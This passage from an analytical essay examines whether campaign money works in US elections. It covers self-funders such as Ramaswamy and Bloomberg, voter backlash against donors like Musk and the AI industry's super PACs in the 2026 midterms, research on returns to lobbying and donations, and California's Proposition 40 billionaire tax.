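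Acton also cited Ramaswamy's fortune in her fundraising. *The truth about Vivek Ramaswamy* (Acton, 2026) told supporters that he had spent nearly $50 million of his own money attacking her, and asked them for $5 to stop "a total billionaire takeover in Ohio". She won by 52 percent to 45.

Many other things might explain his loss. Sunny (2026), in *US Midterms*, writes that one of his advertisements, which showed Acton's estranged mother calling her a liar, divided Republicans. Sunny also points to polls suggesting that household costs had hurt him before the advertisement ran. Republicans did badly in much of the country. In Georgia, another Republican billionaire, Rick Jackson, lost the race for governor to Keisha Lance Bottoms. But Gioino (2026), in *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics*, reports that Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, also lost. Abbott had begun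 the year with $105.7 million in his campaign account and was not running on a personal fortune. The 2026 general elections are therefore poor evidence that self-funding in particular fails.

### Self-funders who won

The table sets some of the losses beside campaigns that succeeded.

| Candidate | Office | Own money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jon Corzine | US senator, New Jersey, 2000 | $62 million | Won |
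| Michael Bloomberg | Mayor of New York, 2001 | $74 million | Won by 2.4 points |
| Jon Corzine | Governor of New Jersey, 2005 | $42 million | Won |
| Donald Trump | President, 2016 | $66 million | Won |
| Al Checchi | Governor of California, 1998 | Over $40 million | Lost primary |
| Meg Whitman | Governor of California, 2010 | $144 million | Lost general election |
| Michael Bloomberg | President, 2020 | $1.12 billion | Lost primaries |
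| Tom Steyer | President, 2020 | $342 million | Lost primaries |
| Tom Steyer | Governor of California, 2026 | $216 million | Third in primary |
| Saikat Chakrabarti | US House, California, 2026 | About $10 million | Lost primary |
| Vivek Ramaswamy | Governor of Ohio, 2026 | At least $41 million | Lost general election |

Two other candidates who paid for their own campaigns won. Rick Scott, a Republican businessman, narrowly won the 2010 election for governor of Florida. J.B. Pritzker, a Democrat and an heir to the Hyatt hotel fortune, won the 2018 election for governor of Illinois.

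The amount spent does not separate winners from losers. Bloomberg's winning first campaign for mayor cost $74 million, according to City & State New York's *Bloomberg’s campaign spending, by the numbers* (2020), or about $99 for each of his 744,757 votes. That is close to what Steyer spent per vote in 2026, and considerably more after adjusting for inflation.

Favourable politics helped most of the winners. Corzine and Pritzker were Democrats in states that usually elect Democrats, so the nomination was the harder part. Once nominated, they got votes for being Democrats that they didn't have to win through advertising. Scott ran in a very good year for Republicans. Whitman also won her Republican primary that year, but her party was a disadvantage in California.

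Bloomberg's 2001 victory is different, because he was a Republican in a heavily Democratic city. He had been a Democrat, and by changing parties he avoided a crowded Democratic primary. He won the Republican primary with just 48,055 votes. The general election was eight weeks after the attacks of September 11, and the then extremely popular outgoing Republican mayor, Rudy Giuliani, endorsed him. Bloomberg won by 35,489 votes. In a race that close, either his money or Giuliani's endorsement could easily have made the difference.

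Some of the winners also had rich opponents. Corzine's Republican opponent in 2005, Doug Forrester, spent at least $30 million of his own money, and Pritzker beat a very wealthy governor. When two self-funders face each other, one of them has to win, so a race like Corzine's adds a win to the self-funders' record without showing that money beats a candidate who lacks it.

Political experience is a poor predictor of which self-funded candidates win. Corzine, Pritzker, Scott and Bloomberg had never won an election before the ones that first put them in office. Bloomberg had served three terms as mayor when he lost in 2020, and Steyer had spent more than a decade funding political causes and ballot measures before he lost.

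With so few cases, even the pattern for party advantage could be due to chance. Of the four winners, Bloomberg (as mayor), Corzine, Pritzker and Scott, three ran in a state or year that favored their party. If half of all self-funders had that advantage and it made no difference, at least three of four winners would still have it 31 percent of the time. These are also famous campaigns, which people remember because the sums or the results were surprising. Magnolia Tribune's *Interesting article on political self-funding* (2010) gives a less selective list, though not a much larger one, of the ten biggest self-funders in state races in 2010. Only Scott and Rick Snyder of Michigan won, and six of the eight losers did not get past the primary.

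Brown's larger set of elections is better evidence that circumstances matter more than a personal fortune. When he separated donated from personal money in his 2009 estimates, incumbency was associated with 6 to 7 extra percentage points of the vote, and an extra $10 million of the candidate's own money with 1 to 3. Candidates with both advantages can still lose, as Corzine did when he ran for re-election in 2009.

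## Do voters turn against candidates backed by very rich donors?

Steyer and Ramaswamy spent their own fortunes, and their opponents made sure voters knew it. When a candidate's money comes from someone else, many voters never find out who gave it. Backlash means votes or support lost because the public sees who is paying, so it happens only if voters learn who the donor is and dislike what they learn enough to stay home or vote for someone else.

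Even a strong reaction does little damage if few people know. Suppose a donor's advertisements win a candidate g points of the vote, a share k of voters learn who paid, and the candidate's support among those voters falls by d points. The candidate's overall gain is

g − kd

A rich donor's money hurts a candidate overall when it loses more votes among people who learn of the donor than it wins through advertising. By Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw's estimates, a Senate candidate gains about 1 point by going from the heaviest advertising disadvantage to the heaviest advantage. If the candidate loses 9 points among voters who learn who the donor is, the money hurts the candidate overall once more than one voter in nine knows. If the candidate loses only 2 points among them, more than half the electorate has to know.

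### Telling voters about donors

The 9-point figure comes from a survey experiment in *Voters Use Campaign Finance Transparency and Compliance Information* (Wood 2022). Wood asked 504 people about an imaginary primary for their state senate between two candidates, Johnson and Conley. Johnson matched the respondent's ideology, and Conley usually took a more extreme position. Some respondents also saw grades from a nonpartisan group. Johnson got a C for transparency because groups with anonymous donors supported her, and Conley got an A for disclosing more than the law required.

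The grades lowered respondents' average likelihood of voting for Johnson from 54.8 to 45.6 and raised Conley's by about 4 points. Johnson had broken no law and could not control what the outside groups did. Part of the drop in Johnson's support may reflect the C grade itself, or the contrast with Conley's A.

In a second experiment, 1,490 people each made six choices between two candidates whose policies, experience and finances varied at random. They were about 6 percentage points more likely to choose a candidate who discouraged support from groups with anonymous donors than one who had such support. The advantage was 7 points among Democrats and 5 among Republicans, and it mostly persisted when the candidate and the respondent disagreed about immigration or sex education. Breaking the disclosure rules, by missing a deadline or leaving out contributions, reduced a candidate's chance of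 being chosen by 12 points.

These experiments concern secret donors, who may bother voters for different reasons than rich ones do. Dowling and Miller (2017), in *Experimental Evidence on the Relationship Between Candidate Funding Sources and Voter Evaluations*, varied the source of an imaginary candidate's money. On average, respondents rated the candidate higher when most of the money came from individuals rather than interest groups. But a billionaire is an individual too, so this result doesn't show how voters would react to a donor like Musk.

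Both of Wood's experiments involved primaries, where candidates share a party. In a general election, Wood notes, voters learn more from the party label than from information about donors. A Republican who dislikes the Republican candidate's donors can act on that only by helping the Democrat, so the penalty in a general election is probably well below 9 points.

### Do voters find out?

Wood's survey told respondents about the donors, but few people look up this information on their own. In one experiment on a ballot measure, participants could choose which articles to read, and the two with the most detail about donors attracted the fewest readers. The Institute for Free Speech, which opposes many disclosure rules, also reports that access to basic information about the measure's backers did not help participants identify which interest groups supported it.

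Doherty, Goodman and colleagues (2026) reported in *The midterms' new big players are pushing agendas* that only 9 percent of Americans in an April 2026 poll had heard of Leading the Future, then one of the best-funded super PACs in the country, while 48 percent had heard of the National Rifle Association. When asked who was spending the most on the midterms, respondents most often named the oil and gas industry, which was wrong.

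If 9 percent of voters know who is behind a candidate's advertisements and their support falls by 9 points, the candidate loses 0.8 points overall. That is close to the most the advertisements could gain the candidate. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because people who have heard of a super PAC may not know which candidates it supports, and people who follow politics that closely tend to have made up their minds.

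Respondents in the same poll were much less likely to choose a candidate whose backers wanted looser AI rules than one whose backers wanted stricter rules. But the question told them what the backers wanted, so their answers may reflect their views on AI rules rather than on big donors. The poll also suggested that in the closest races some endorsements would lose a candidate far more support than they gained, according to Political Wire's *Trump’s Endorsement Can Backfire in Swing Districts* (2026). Candidates will lose support this way mainly when somebody, usually the opponent, pays to tell voters who the backers are.

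### Musk in Wisconsin

Most Wisconsin voters would have known that Elon Musk was backing Brad Schimel, the conservative candidate in the April 2025 election for a state supreme court seat. Musk spent more than $20 million to help him, according to Virginia Tech's *Elon Musk retains power, influence despite Wisconsin loss, expert explains* (2025). Musk also held a rally in Green Bay two days before the vote and handed $1 million cheques to two people there. The political communications scholar Cayce Myers said Musk's fame automatically drew attention to his actions. The ballot did not show the candidates' parties, which should have given voters more reason to think about who was funding the campaigns.

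Schimel lost to the liberal candidate, Susan Crawford, by about 10 points. Two years earlier, in 2023, a liberal had won a seat on the same court by about 11 points without Musk being involved. Many people concluded from Schimel's loss that Musk had cost him votes, but the similar margins suggest that Musk's involvement either made little difference or won him about as many votes as it lost. This is only one comparison, between different candidates in different years, so it cannot rule out an effect of a few points in either direction.

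Musk said in May 2025 that he would do "a lot less" political spending in future, but would spend again if he saw a reason. By October 2026 he had spent more than he did in the 2024 elections.

### Musk in Texas

Tallies of Musk's 2026 spending differ because they stop at different dates and include different organisations. *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats* (Mesa, 2026) gives a total of $445.6 million through October 14, which includes money from a nonprofit that Musk controls but leaves out later gifts and money for groups that do not report to the FEC. *Elon Musk's record $474 million election bet backfires in Texas* (Barrett, 2026) gives the higher total. According to Cameron, federal records listed only about $110 million as Musk's individual contributions by mid-October, because he sent much of the rest through a trust, the nonprofit and other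 entities.

Mesa's account shows where most of the money went.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| America PAC, which Musk founded | $216 million | Getting Republicans to vote, including a field campaign in Texas |
| Senate Leadership Fund | $168 million | Republican Senate candidates; $158 million went on to Texas PAC, which supported Paxton |
| Congressional Leadership Fund | $30 million | Republican House candidates |
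| Lone Star Liberty PAC | $10 million | Paxton |
| A super PAC for Nate Morris | $10 million | Kentucky's Republican Senate primary, which Morris lost |

In all, Musk put more than $200 million into helping Paxton. When the spending began in September, Democrats said they would make Musk a target of criticism in close races. Talarico's campaign was more careful, because many Texans admire Musk as an entrepreneur. Its advertisement warned that Musk might buy the state, and Talarico told voters that the Senate seat did not belong to Musk. Talarico also accused Musk of wanting to buy a state park in South Texas, but offered no evidence that Musk had traded political support for public land. Paxton did not talk about Musk.

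Talarico won, becoming the first Democrat to win a Senate race in Texas since 1988. He also had a billionaire backer, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, who directed $16.5 million to supporting him. If voters objected to rich donors in general, they either objected less to Hoffman or had heard less about him.

The two sides advertised on similar scales, so the race did not test what happens when one side advertises far more than the other. Total advertising spending passed $500 million, and outside groups supporting Paxton accounted for about $239 million of it. Talarico's campaign raised $146.3 million, but each dollar bought more airtime because federal law entitles candidates to a television station's lowest rates in the weeks before an election, while super PACs have to pay whatever the station charges. Based on the estimates in the earlier section on votes, advertising this evenly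 matched should hardly affect the result. Paxton could therefore have lost without any backlash, because the money did not give him much of an advantage.

### The AI industry's super PACs

The AI industry was divided over what it wanted from the midterms. Leading the Future, a network launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from the AI company Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans.

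Published totals for this money measure different things. Campaign Legal Center counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to super PACs and to nonprofits that do not disclose their donors, whether or not those groups had spent it. Stan reports, from a tracker run by the writer Molly White, that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. OpenSecrets had counted $43.3 million in congressional races by mid-July, according to WYSU (2026). The $250 million in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) also includes the cryptocurrency industry's much larger spending.

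The most expensive fight was the June primary for New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. The district is so Democratic that the primary was likely to decide who represented it. One candidate, state assembly member Alex Bores, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law. An early advertisement against him argued that laws like it would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

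Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and that Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) uses federal records to calculate a slightly lower total of $21.3 million for the two networks. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

Leading the Future kept one of its main opponents out of Congress, but the winner holds similar views on AI regulation. The attacks also drew attention to the issue. Bores told The Intercept that the spending had helped "to elevate the issue of AI", and Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that industry money had made AI more visible to voters. That attention hurts Leading the Future if most voters want stricter rules.

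The result is weak evidence on whether voters punish candidates for taking AI money. Leading the Future opposed Bores but didn't back any of his rivals. Bores was the candidate with millions of dollars of AI money behind him, so voters who disliked the industry's involvement had a reason to choose someone else. The attacks on Bores may have worked, the AI money supporting him may have put voters off, or voters may have preferred Lasher for other reasons.

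In South Carolina's Senate race, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to help the Republican, Darline Graham, according to Stan. White puts the AI money behind her at nearly $4.1 million across the primary runoff and the general election. The industry spent more on this race than on any other competitive general election race. Graham lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline."

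At the earlier estimate of $200 per vote, $4.8 million would have won Graham about 24,000 votes. About 1.7 million people voted in South Carolina's 2022 midterm, so taking that many votes from Andrews would have improved Graham's margin by just under 3 points. The money could have changed the result only if the race was already close.

### Backlash, weak money or a national swing

By the morning after the election, White had counted twelve competitive races with a declared winner in which crypto or AI super PACs had spent money. The super PACs' side lost nine of them, which could suggest that voters punished rich donors. The super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side, but more than $64 million of the losing money was the crypto industry's spending on one Senate race in Ohio, so the totals are weak evidence about the effect of AI money.

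Counting wins and losses also cannot show why candidates lost. In a year when the country moves 10 points towards the Democrats, a hypothetical Republican who would normally win by 4 points would lose by 6 if her rich donor's money had no effect. She would lose by 5 if the money improved her margin by 1 point, and by 9 if backlash against the donor worsened it by 3. The count would record the same defeat in all three cases. Detecting the backlash would require comparing her with similar Republicans who had no such donor.

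Polling showed a national swing toward Democrats long before most of this money arrived. In May 2026, a New York Times/Siena poll found Democrats ahead by 10 points among registered voters, according to the Miami Herald. Trump had won the 2024 national vote by about 1.5 points, so the swing was 11 to 12 points. If Texas, which Trump carried by about 14 points, swung by the same amount, a typical Republican there would still lead by about 2.

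Paxton was a weaker candidate than a typical Republican. In May, when he was challenging Senator John Cornyn for the nomination, he was widely seen as the riskier choice against Talarico, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Paxton Nod Rewards His Loyalty, Irks Senate Republicans* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that some Republicans blamed Trump for supporting a candidate who had faced years of scandals. Losing another 2 points for those reasons would have been enough.

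Results elsewhere also suggest that Democrats did not need Musk to win Texas. They won Senate seats in Kansas and South Carolina, which Trump had carried by about 16 and 18 points, more than his margin in Texas. No donor spent on Musk's Texas scale in either state, and AI groups put only $81,000 into Kansas. Governor Greg Abbott also lost in Texas, but his opponent, Gina Hinojosa, had attacked him over Musk, whose $5.5 million made him Abbott's largest donor of the cycle, according to her campaign. Abbott's defeat alone therefore doesn't show whether Musk's backing hurt Republicans or they would have lost anyway.

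In the closest races where the two AI networks spent money, party explains the results better than the source of the money does. Most of the Republicans that either network backed in those races lost, according to Stan. If voters had been punishing opponents of AI regulation, they would have spared Public First's candidates. In Alabama, the Public First network spent $960,000 to help the Republican Rhett Marques in his House primary, and he lost the general election in a district that the state had redrawn to favour Republicans. In Colorado, it spent $600,000 against a Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans, who lost to the Democrat Manny Rutinel.

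The national swing cannot explain defeats in primaries, such as Morris's in Kentucky after Musk's $10 million gift. Backlash may have hurt Morris, but the money may also have had little effect, or his opponent may have been stronger. Kentucky Republicans chose Andy Barr, who went on to win the seat.

Comparisons between states would not detect a backlash that affected every state. If Musk and the AI companies made Republicans everywhere look like the party of billionaires, they may have added to the national swing. There is good evidence that the AI industry was unpopular. In an NBC News poll in early March, 26 percent of voters viewed AI positively and 46 percent negatively (Angelo 2026, *People really hate AI but not as much as Iran—or Democrats*). On election day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow 2026) reports that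 opposition to data centres helped shape key races.

Most of this is dislike of what the industry does rather than what it spends. Someone who doesn't want a data centre next door may vote against "Data Center Darline" without knowing or caring who paid for her advertisements. In that case, the donors' mistake was to support an unpopular cause, and a poorer group would have had the same problem supporting it.

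### How donors adapted

The AI networks had become more cautious well before election day. They spent $50.7 million in the primaries, mostly on competitive races, but by late October only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent.

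Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which campaigns for tighter limits on political money, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centres and AI. Fear of backlash would explain the retreat, but so would a wish to get more for their money. Advertising changes more votes in primaries, and backing a sure winner may bring access to a future lawmaker at little risk. It also improves a group's win record. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) points out that the crypto and AI super PACs were undefeated in races where their candidates were already certain to win.

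Leading the Future later switched from advertisements about state AI laws to attacks on Bores over his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the federal immigration authorities. This argument was more likely to persuade voters in a Manhattan primary than the case for lighter regulation. Viewers of these attacks might not have realized that the sponsor's real concern was an AI safety law.

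The network also moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks the FEC's disclosure rules. Unfamiliar company names make political money harder to follow, but the press had already identified Leading the Future's main donors.

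Brockman responded by giving less. Leading the Future had said that he and his wife would donate $50 million in total, but they never gave the second $25 million. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June he told OpenAI's staff that they had no plans to give more, and that he felt terrible about how much of a distraction the super PAC had become. Ten days earlier, OpenAI had said that no outside political group spoke for it. In July, some of its employees together pledged over $200,000 to the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that wants stronger AI rules.

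The pressure on Brockman seems to have come largely from his own colleagues. They could make his donations a problem for him without changing any votes, because an AI company depends on staff who could easily find work elsewhere. Musk, who controls his companies much more firmly, may have less to fear from employees. The Guardrails Alliance said that pressure from inside and outside OpenAI had changed Brockman's mind, though the group had an interest in claiming credit.

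Anthropic kept its distance in another way, by giving millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First on condition that none of it went towards elections. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the gift as restricted to policy education. The condition may matter less than it appears, since money for education can free other donors' money for campaigns.

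### Does hidden money escape?

Opponents cannot make a donor their main theme if the donor stays anonymous. Donors can do this fairly easily by giving to nonprofits that keep their donors secret, which can then give to super PACs. Mesa's list of the largest donors of 2026 includes three nonprofits with ties to the parties, which together gave about $339 million: One Nation on the Republican side, and Majority Forward and House Majority Forward on the Democratic side. The two Democratic groups gave about $201 million of this, and Democrats still won both chambers.

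Donors can also stay hidden until after the election by giving late. The last reports before the election covered gifts only through October 14, so voters had no official record of who gave to super PACs in the final three weeks. Cameron reports that 22 super PACs formed in the last ten weeks of the campaign and spent about $637 million. Some of their donors were public before the vote, but others could give too late for anyone to react.

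Keeping donors secret can also hurt a candidate. Wood's respondents turned against Johnson because her supporters' donors were anonymous, so an opponent who cannot name the donor can still attack the secrecy. Wood did not test a named billionaire alongside an anonymous group, so the experiments do not show which would hurt a candidate more. For most candidates, that probably depends on whether anyone raises the subject. Reporters and rival campaigns may not notice a few hundred thousand dollars from an unfamiliar group, but they would look for the source of $200 million spent in a single state.

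Anonymity also suits some purposes better than others. A donor who only wants a candidate to win loses nothing by staying anonymous. A super PAC that wants to frighten lawmakers has to make sure they know it exists and what it will punish, but voters don't need to know. Someone who wants a favour can privately tell the candidate about a gift to a nonprofit, as long as the two don't coordinate how the group spends it. The candidate then knows who gave the money, but voters don't, so they can't hold the donor's support against the candidate.

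## When does political money get what it pays for?

An official who knows about a donor's gift can reward the donor with something smaller than a vote, such as a half-hour meeting. Such access is the benefit that researchers can test most directly, because they can request meetings and see who gets them.

### Donors meet more senior people

*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) describes an experiment with CREDO Action, a liberal group that wanted Congress to ban a chemical. In the summer of 2013, the group emailed 191 House offices, all of one party, and asked each to meet about a dozen CREDO members from its district, all of whom had given money to political campaigns. The researchers put similar offices in groups of three and randomly picked one from each group to receive an email that called the visitors political donors. The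 other two offices received the same request, except that it called the visitors constituents.

| Most senior person offered | Visitors described as constituents | Visitors described as donors |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| At least the chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| At least a senior aide | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Donors were hardly more likely to get a meeting, but they met more important people. Chance would rarely produce gaps as large as those in the second and third rows. Still, the numbers are small. Eight of the 64 offices that heard about donors offered a meeting with the member or the chief of staff, compared with three of the other 127.

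The emails did not name the visitors or say that they had donated to that particular member. Someone who has written the member a large cheque can probably expect a warmer welcome than these visitors got. But some offices may have responded to the word "donors" because they took it as a sign that the group cared more about the issue.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether access changes policy. Only nine members agreed to cosponsor the bill during the study, the same proportion in each set of offices, and the House never voted on it.

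Clients seem to pay lobbyists for their relationships with politicians as well as for their expertise. *The Political Power of Firms* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2025) reviews research showing that lobbyists who once worked for a senator lose about a quarter of their income as soon as that senator leaves Congress. When a politician moves to a committee that handles unrelated matters, the lobbyists connected to that politician also tend to switch to the new subject.

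### Do companies gain when their candidates win?

If access led to valuable decisions, a company should be worth more when a politician it has supported wins. Comparing companies by how many winners they supported can't test this, because successful companies give to more politicians. But luck largely decides a race that ends 50.1 to 49.9, so companies that backed the narrow winner should resemble companies that backed the narrow loser, except that their candidate took office.

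Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch made this comparison in *Quid Pro Quo?* (2020). They covered 18,744 races from 1980 to 2010 and nearly 150,000 contributions, according to Kellogg Insight (2017), a Northwestern University publication. Their summary for the Cato Institute reports that the share prices of the two groups moved almost identically after the election. They also found no gain in races for governor or the Senate, or among companies with few other political connections. A second method, using changes in betting odds during Senate campaigns, produced nearly the same result.

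Fowler and his colleagues can rule out an average gain of more than 0.3 percent of a company's value. For a company worth $10 billion, that is $30 million, so a gain too small for the study to detect could still be 3,000 times the $10,000 that a corporate PAC may give a candidate. They accept that giving could be worthwhile for a large firm, but add that PAC money comes from individual employees, none of whom would gain enough to justify their own contribution.

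The method also measures only the value of one more friend in Congress. A company that already has a hundred may gain little from the next one, even if the hundred are worth a great deal together.

Akey (2013), in *Valuing Changes in Political Networks*, found much larger effects in close special elections, which fill seats that fall vacant between regular elections. Shares in firms that had backed the winners outperformed shares in firms that had backed the losers by 1.7 to 6.8 percent. Special elections are useful to study because investors are not reacting to hundreds of other results on the same night. But close ones are rare, and small samples often produce exaggerated effects, so the much larger study is better evidence about the typical gift.

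Investors also seem unworried when the law restricts donations. *Campaign Finance Regulations and the Return on Investment from Contributions* examined the share prices of affected companies around important campaign finance rulings. The rulings affected hundreds of millions of dollars of corporate giving but had no apparent effect on the companies' value. If the gifts had earned the enormous returns the sugar case suggests, investors should have reacted.

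### The 22,000 percent return

Companies spend far more on lobbying than on donations, and the most famous number in this field is an estimate of the return on lobbying. In 2004 the United States taxed companies' foreign profits at up to 35 percent, but generally only when they brought the money home, so many left it abroad. The American Jobs Creation Act let them bring it back at 5.25 percent for one year. Alexander, Mazza and Scholz (2009), in *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures*, calculated that firms that had lobbied for this tax holiday saved more than $220 in tax for every dollar they spent lobbying for it, a return of 22,000 percent.

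Tax Research UK's *22,000%* (2009), which repeats a Kansas City news report, gives the totals behind the figure. Ninety-three large companies spent $283 million on lobbying and saved more than $62 billion. The Christian Science Monitor (2009) reports that the drug maker Eli Lilly spent $8.52 million and gained more than $2 billion.

The calculation set all the tax that the companies saved against what they had spent on lobbying, as KALW (2012), a San Francisco radio station, explains. It therefore gives lobbying the credit for the entire law, as if Congress would never have passed it otherwise. What the companies bought was a better chance of getting the law. If their lobbying raised that chance by p, the expected gain for each dollar was

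p × $62 billion / $283 million

Nobody knows what p was. If it was 10 percentage points, each dollar brought in about $22. At 1 point, the return was about $2.20, and below half a point the companies lost money.

The $62 billion is probably too high as well, because it assumes the companies would otherwise have paid the full rate on the same profits. Many would instead have left the money abroad and postponed the tax for years.

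Eli Lilly's return is even harder to defend. About 840 firms used the tax holiday to bring home more than $312 billion, and any company with profits abroad could have done the same. Lilly would probably still have gained its $2 billion if it had left the lobbying to others, so the $8.52 million it spent may have earned it almost nothing.

The example is also famous because the lobbying succeeded. *Corporate Tax Holiday an Even Worse Idea the Second Time Around*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, describes a later campaign by a coalition of multinationals for another holiday at about the same rate. Congress did not grant it, so the return on that campaign, measured in 2012, would have been minus 100 percent. A 2017 law eventually set rates of 8 and 15.5 percent on the profits that companies had accumulated abroad.

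### Weak influence that still pays

Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, avoided selecting only lobbying successes by studying 538 energy policies that Congress considered in 2007 and 2008, of which 45 became law. On average, lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by only 0.05 percentage points, partly because supporters and opponents cancelled out about a fifth of each other's effect. Even a group that lobbied alone would have needed to spend at least $3 million to change the chance by 1.2 percentage points.

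But the average policy was worth more than $500 million to a group, so a 1.2-point shift in its chances was worth about $6 million. Kang estimates the average return at 137 to 152 percent. So lobbying can be profitable even if it hardly ever changes the outcome.

These figures depend heavily on Kang's model. Companies report their total lobbying spending but not how much they spend on each policy, so Kang assumes that each group spends until another dollar would bring in only a dollar. The model also treats the main companies in each part of the industry, such as coal or nuclear power, as a single player. If these companies instead leave the lobbying to each other, they stop spending before that point, and lobbying may be more effective than Kang estimates.

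Investors' reactions to a scandal point to a return between Kang's estimate and the famous one. On January 3, 2006, the lobbyist Jack Abramoff pleaded guilty to bribing politicians, and the scrutiny that followed made it harder for all lobbyists to exert influence. Borisov, Goldman and Gupta (2014), in *The corporate value of (corrupt) lobbying*, found that for each extra $100,000 a firm had spent on lobbying over the previous three years, it lost about $1.2 million in value around the date of the plea, or $12 per dollar spent. They suspect that part of this value came from unethical practices, so the figure may be a poor guide to the return on ordinary lobbying.

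Returns also depend on which committees a lobbying group's representatives sit on. In *Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying*, de Figueiredo and Silverman studied universities that lobbied for earmarks, which are sums Congress sets aside for a particular recipient. Universities with no representative on the House or Senate committee that allocates federal money got roughly nothing for their lobbying, while those with a senator on the Senate committee got an average of $11 to $17 for each dollar they spent on lobbying.

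### Money that donation records miss

A company can please a politician in ways that donation and lobbying records don't show. Bombardini and Trebbi tried to add several of these to campaign gifts and lobbying for 716 large American companies in 2015 and 2016. They included charitable grants with a political purpose, the hiring of former officials, and the votes of the companies' workers. The combined total averaged $7 million per company, or 0.05 percent of revenue.

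Across all 716 companies, that comes to about $5 billion a year, roughly 0.13 percent of what the federal government spent in 2016, which is tiny by Tullock's standard. Bombardini and Trebbi consider the sums substantial when compared with chief executives' pay. The median company's total was $2.6 million, while the median chief executive earned $9.9 million.

The largest item in a company's political influence is its workers' votes. Bombardini and Trebbi value each American worker's vote at $145.60, based on an earlier estimate of what votes are worth to politicians, so a company with 100,000 workers in the country gets $14.6 million of influence without paying anything. This could explain why Walmart gives little money to members of Congress from Arkansas, where it has its headquarters. So many of their constituents depend on the company that they will listen to it anyway. Campaign gifts,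 the focus of most research, were the smallest item.

Some corporate charity is politically motivated. Corporate foundations give more to charities in a House member's district when that member joins a committee that matters to the company. Bombardini, Trebbi and their colleagues estimate that 6.3 percent of corporate charitable giving is politically motivated, which would have been about $2.3 billion in 2023.

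Foundation grants can also bring a company apparent support from outsiders. When a federal agency proposes a rule, anyone may comment on it. A nonprofit is 76 percent more likely to comment on the same rule as a company if it has received a grant from that company's foundation, and the two comments often use similar language. Rules that attract more of these comments tend to change in the company's favour. The officials who read them may not know that the company has funded the nonprofit.

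Companies may gain more from hiring people from government than from political donations. In the year after a company appoints someone from a federal agency, the value of the contracts it receives from that agency almost doubles. Some companies may hire such people because they already expect more business from the agency, which would make the effect of hiring look larger than it is.

Bombardini and Trebbi leave out nonprofits that do not disclose their donors, because nobody can trace the money back to a company. These groups may devote only half of their spending to politics, but the limit is easy to avoid. A group that receives a dollar can spend 50 cents on politics and give the rest to a second group, which spends 25 cents and passes on 25 to a third. The political share approaches the whole dollar:

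1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1

After three groups it has already reached 87.5 cents. Lobbying totals are also incomplete, because people who spend less than 20 percent of their time for a client on lobbying do not have to register. The totals may therefore miss a well-timed phone call from a former senator.

### California's tax on billionaires

Private money also had one of its clearest recent successes in a highly visible vote. In November 2026, Californians rejected Proposition 40, a one-time 5 percent tax on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion, by 52.8 to 47.2 percent. Silicon Valley's richest had outspent the tax's supporters by more than 10 to one (Hong 2026, *Silicon Valley’s richest outspent supporters more than 10 to one*). A health care workers' union had proposed the tax to make up for federal cuts. ABC News' *California's Prop 40 'billionaires' tax' measure is rejected,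 AP projects* (2026) reports that it would have applied to about 200 people and that its supporters expected it to raise around $100 billion over five years.

Very rich opponents of the tax contributed $378.4 million, and supporters raised $33.5 million. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin alone gave about $102 million. If the supporters' forecast was right, the opponents spent less than 0.4 percent of what the tax would have cost them, so the spending was worth it for them as a group if it reduced the chance of the tax by even 0.4 percentage points.

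Some of the $378.4 million paid for two other measures, Propositions 41 and 42, which tech billionaires had put on the ballot to cancel the tax. Proposition 42 prohibits new taxes on personal property, including business holdings, intellectual property and financial assets. When two conflicting measures pass in California, the one with more votes prevails, so the billionaires could have escaped the tax even if Proposition 40 had passed.

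Proposition 42 passed. *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026) reports that billionaires put $159 million into it. Campaign advertisements presented it as a way to protect pensions and retirement accounts, and firefighter and police unions supported it. The union behind Proposition 40 plans to try again in 2028, according to LAist's *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax* (2026), but Proposition 42 will now be an obstacle.

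The opponents of Proposition 40 had advantages besides money. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, opposed it because he thought billionaires would leave the state, and he called for a national tax instead. He also endorsed Proposition 42. The state Democratic Party and Senator Bernie Sanders backed the tax, but San Francisco's local Democratic committee voted 17 to 4 against it, so Democratic voters got conflicting guidance from their party.

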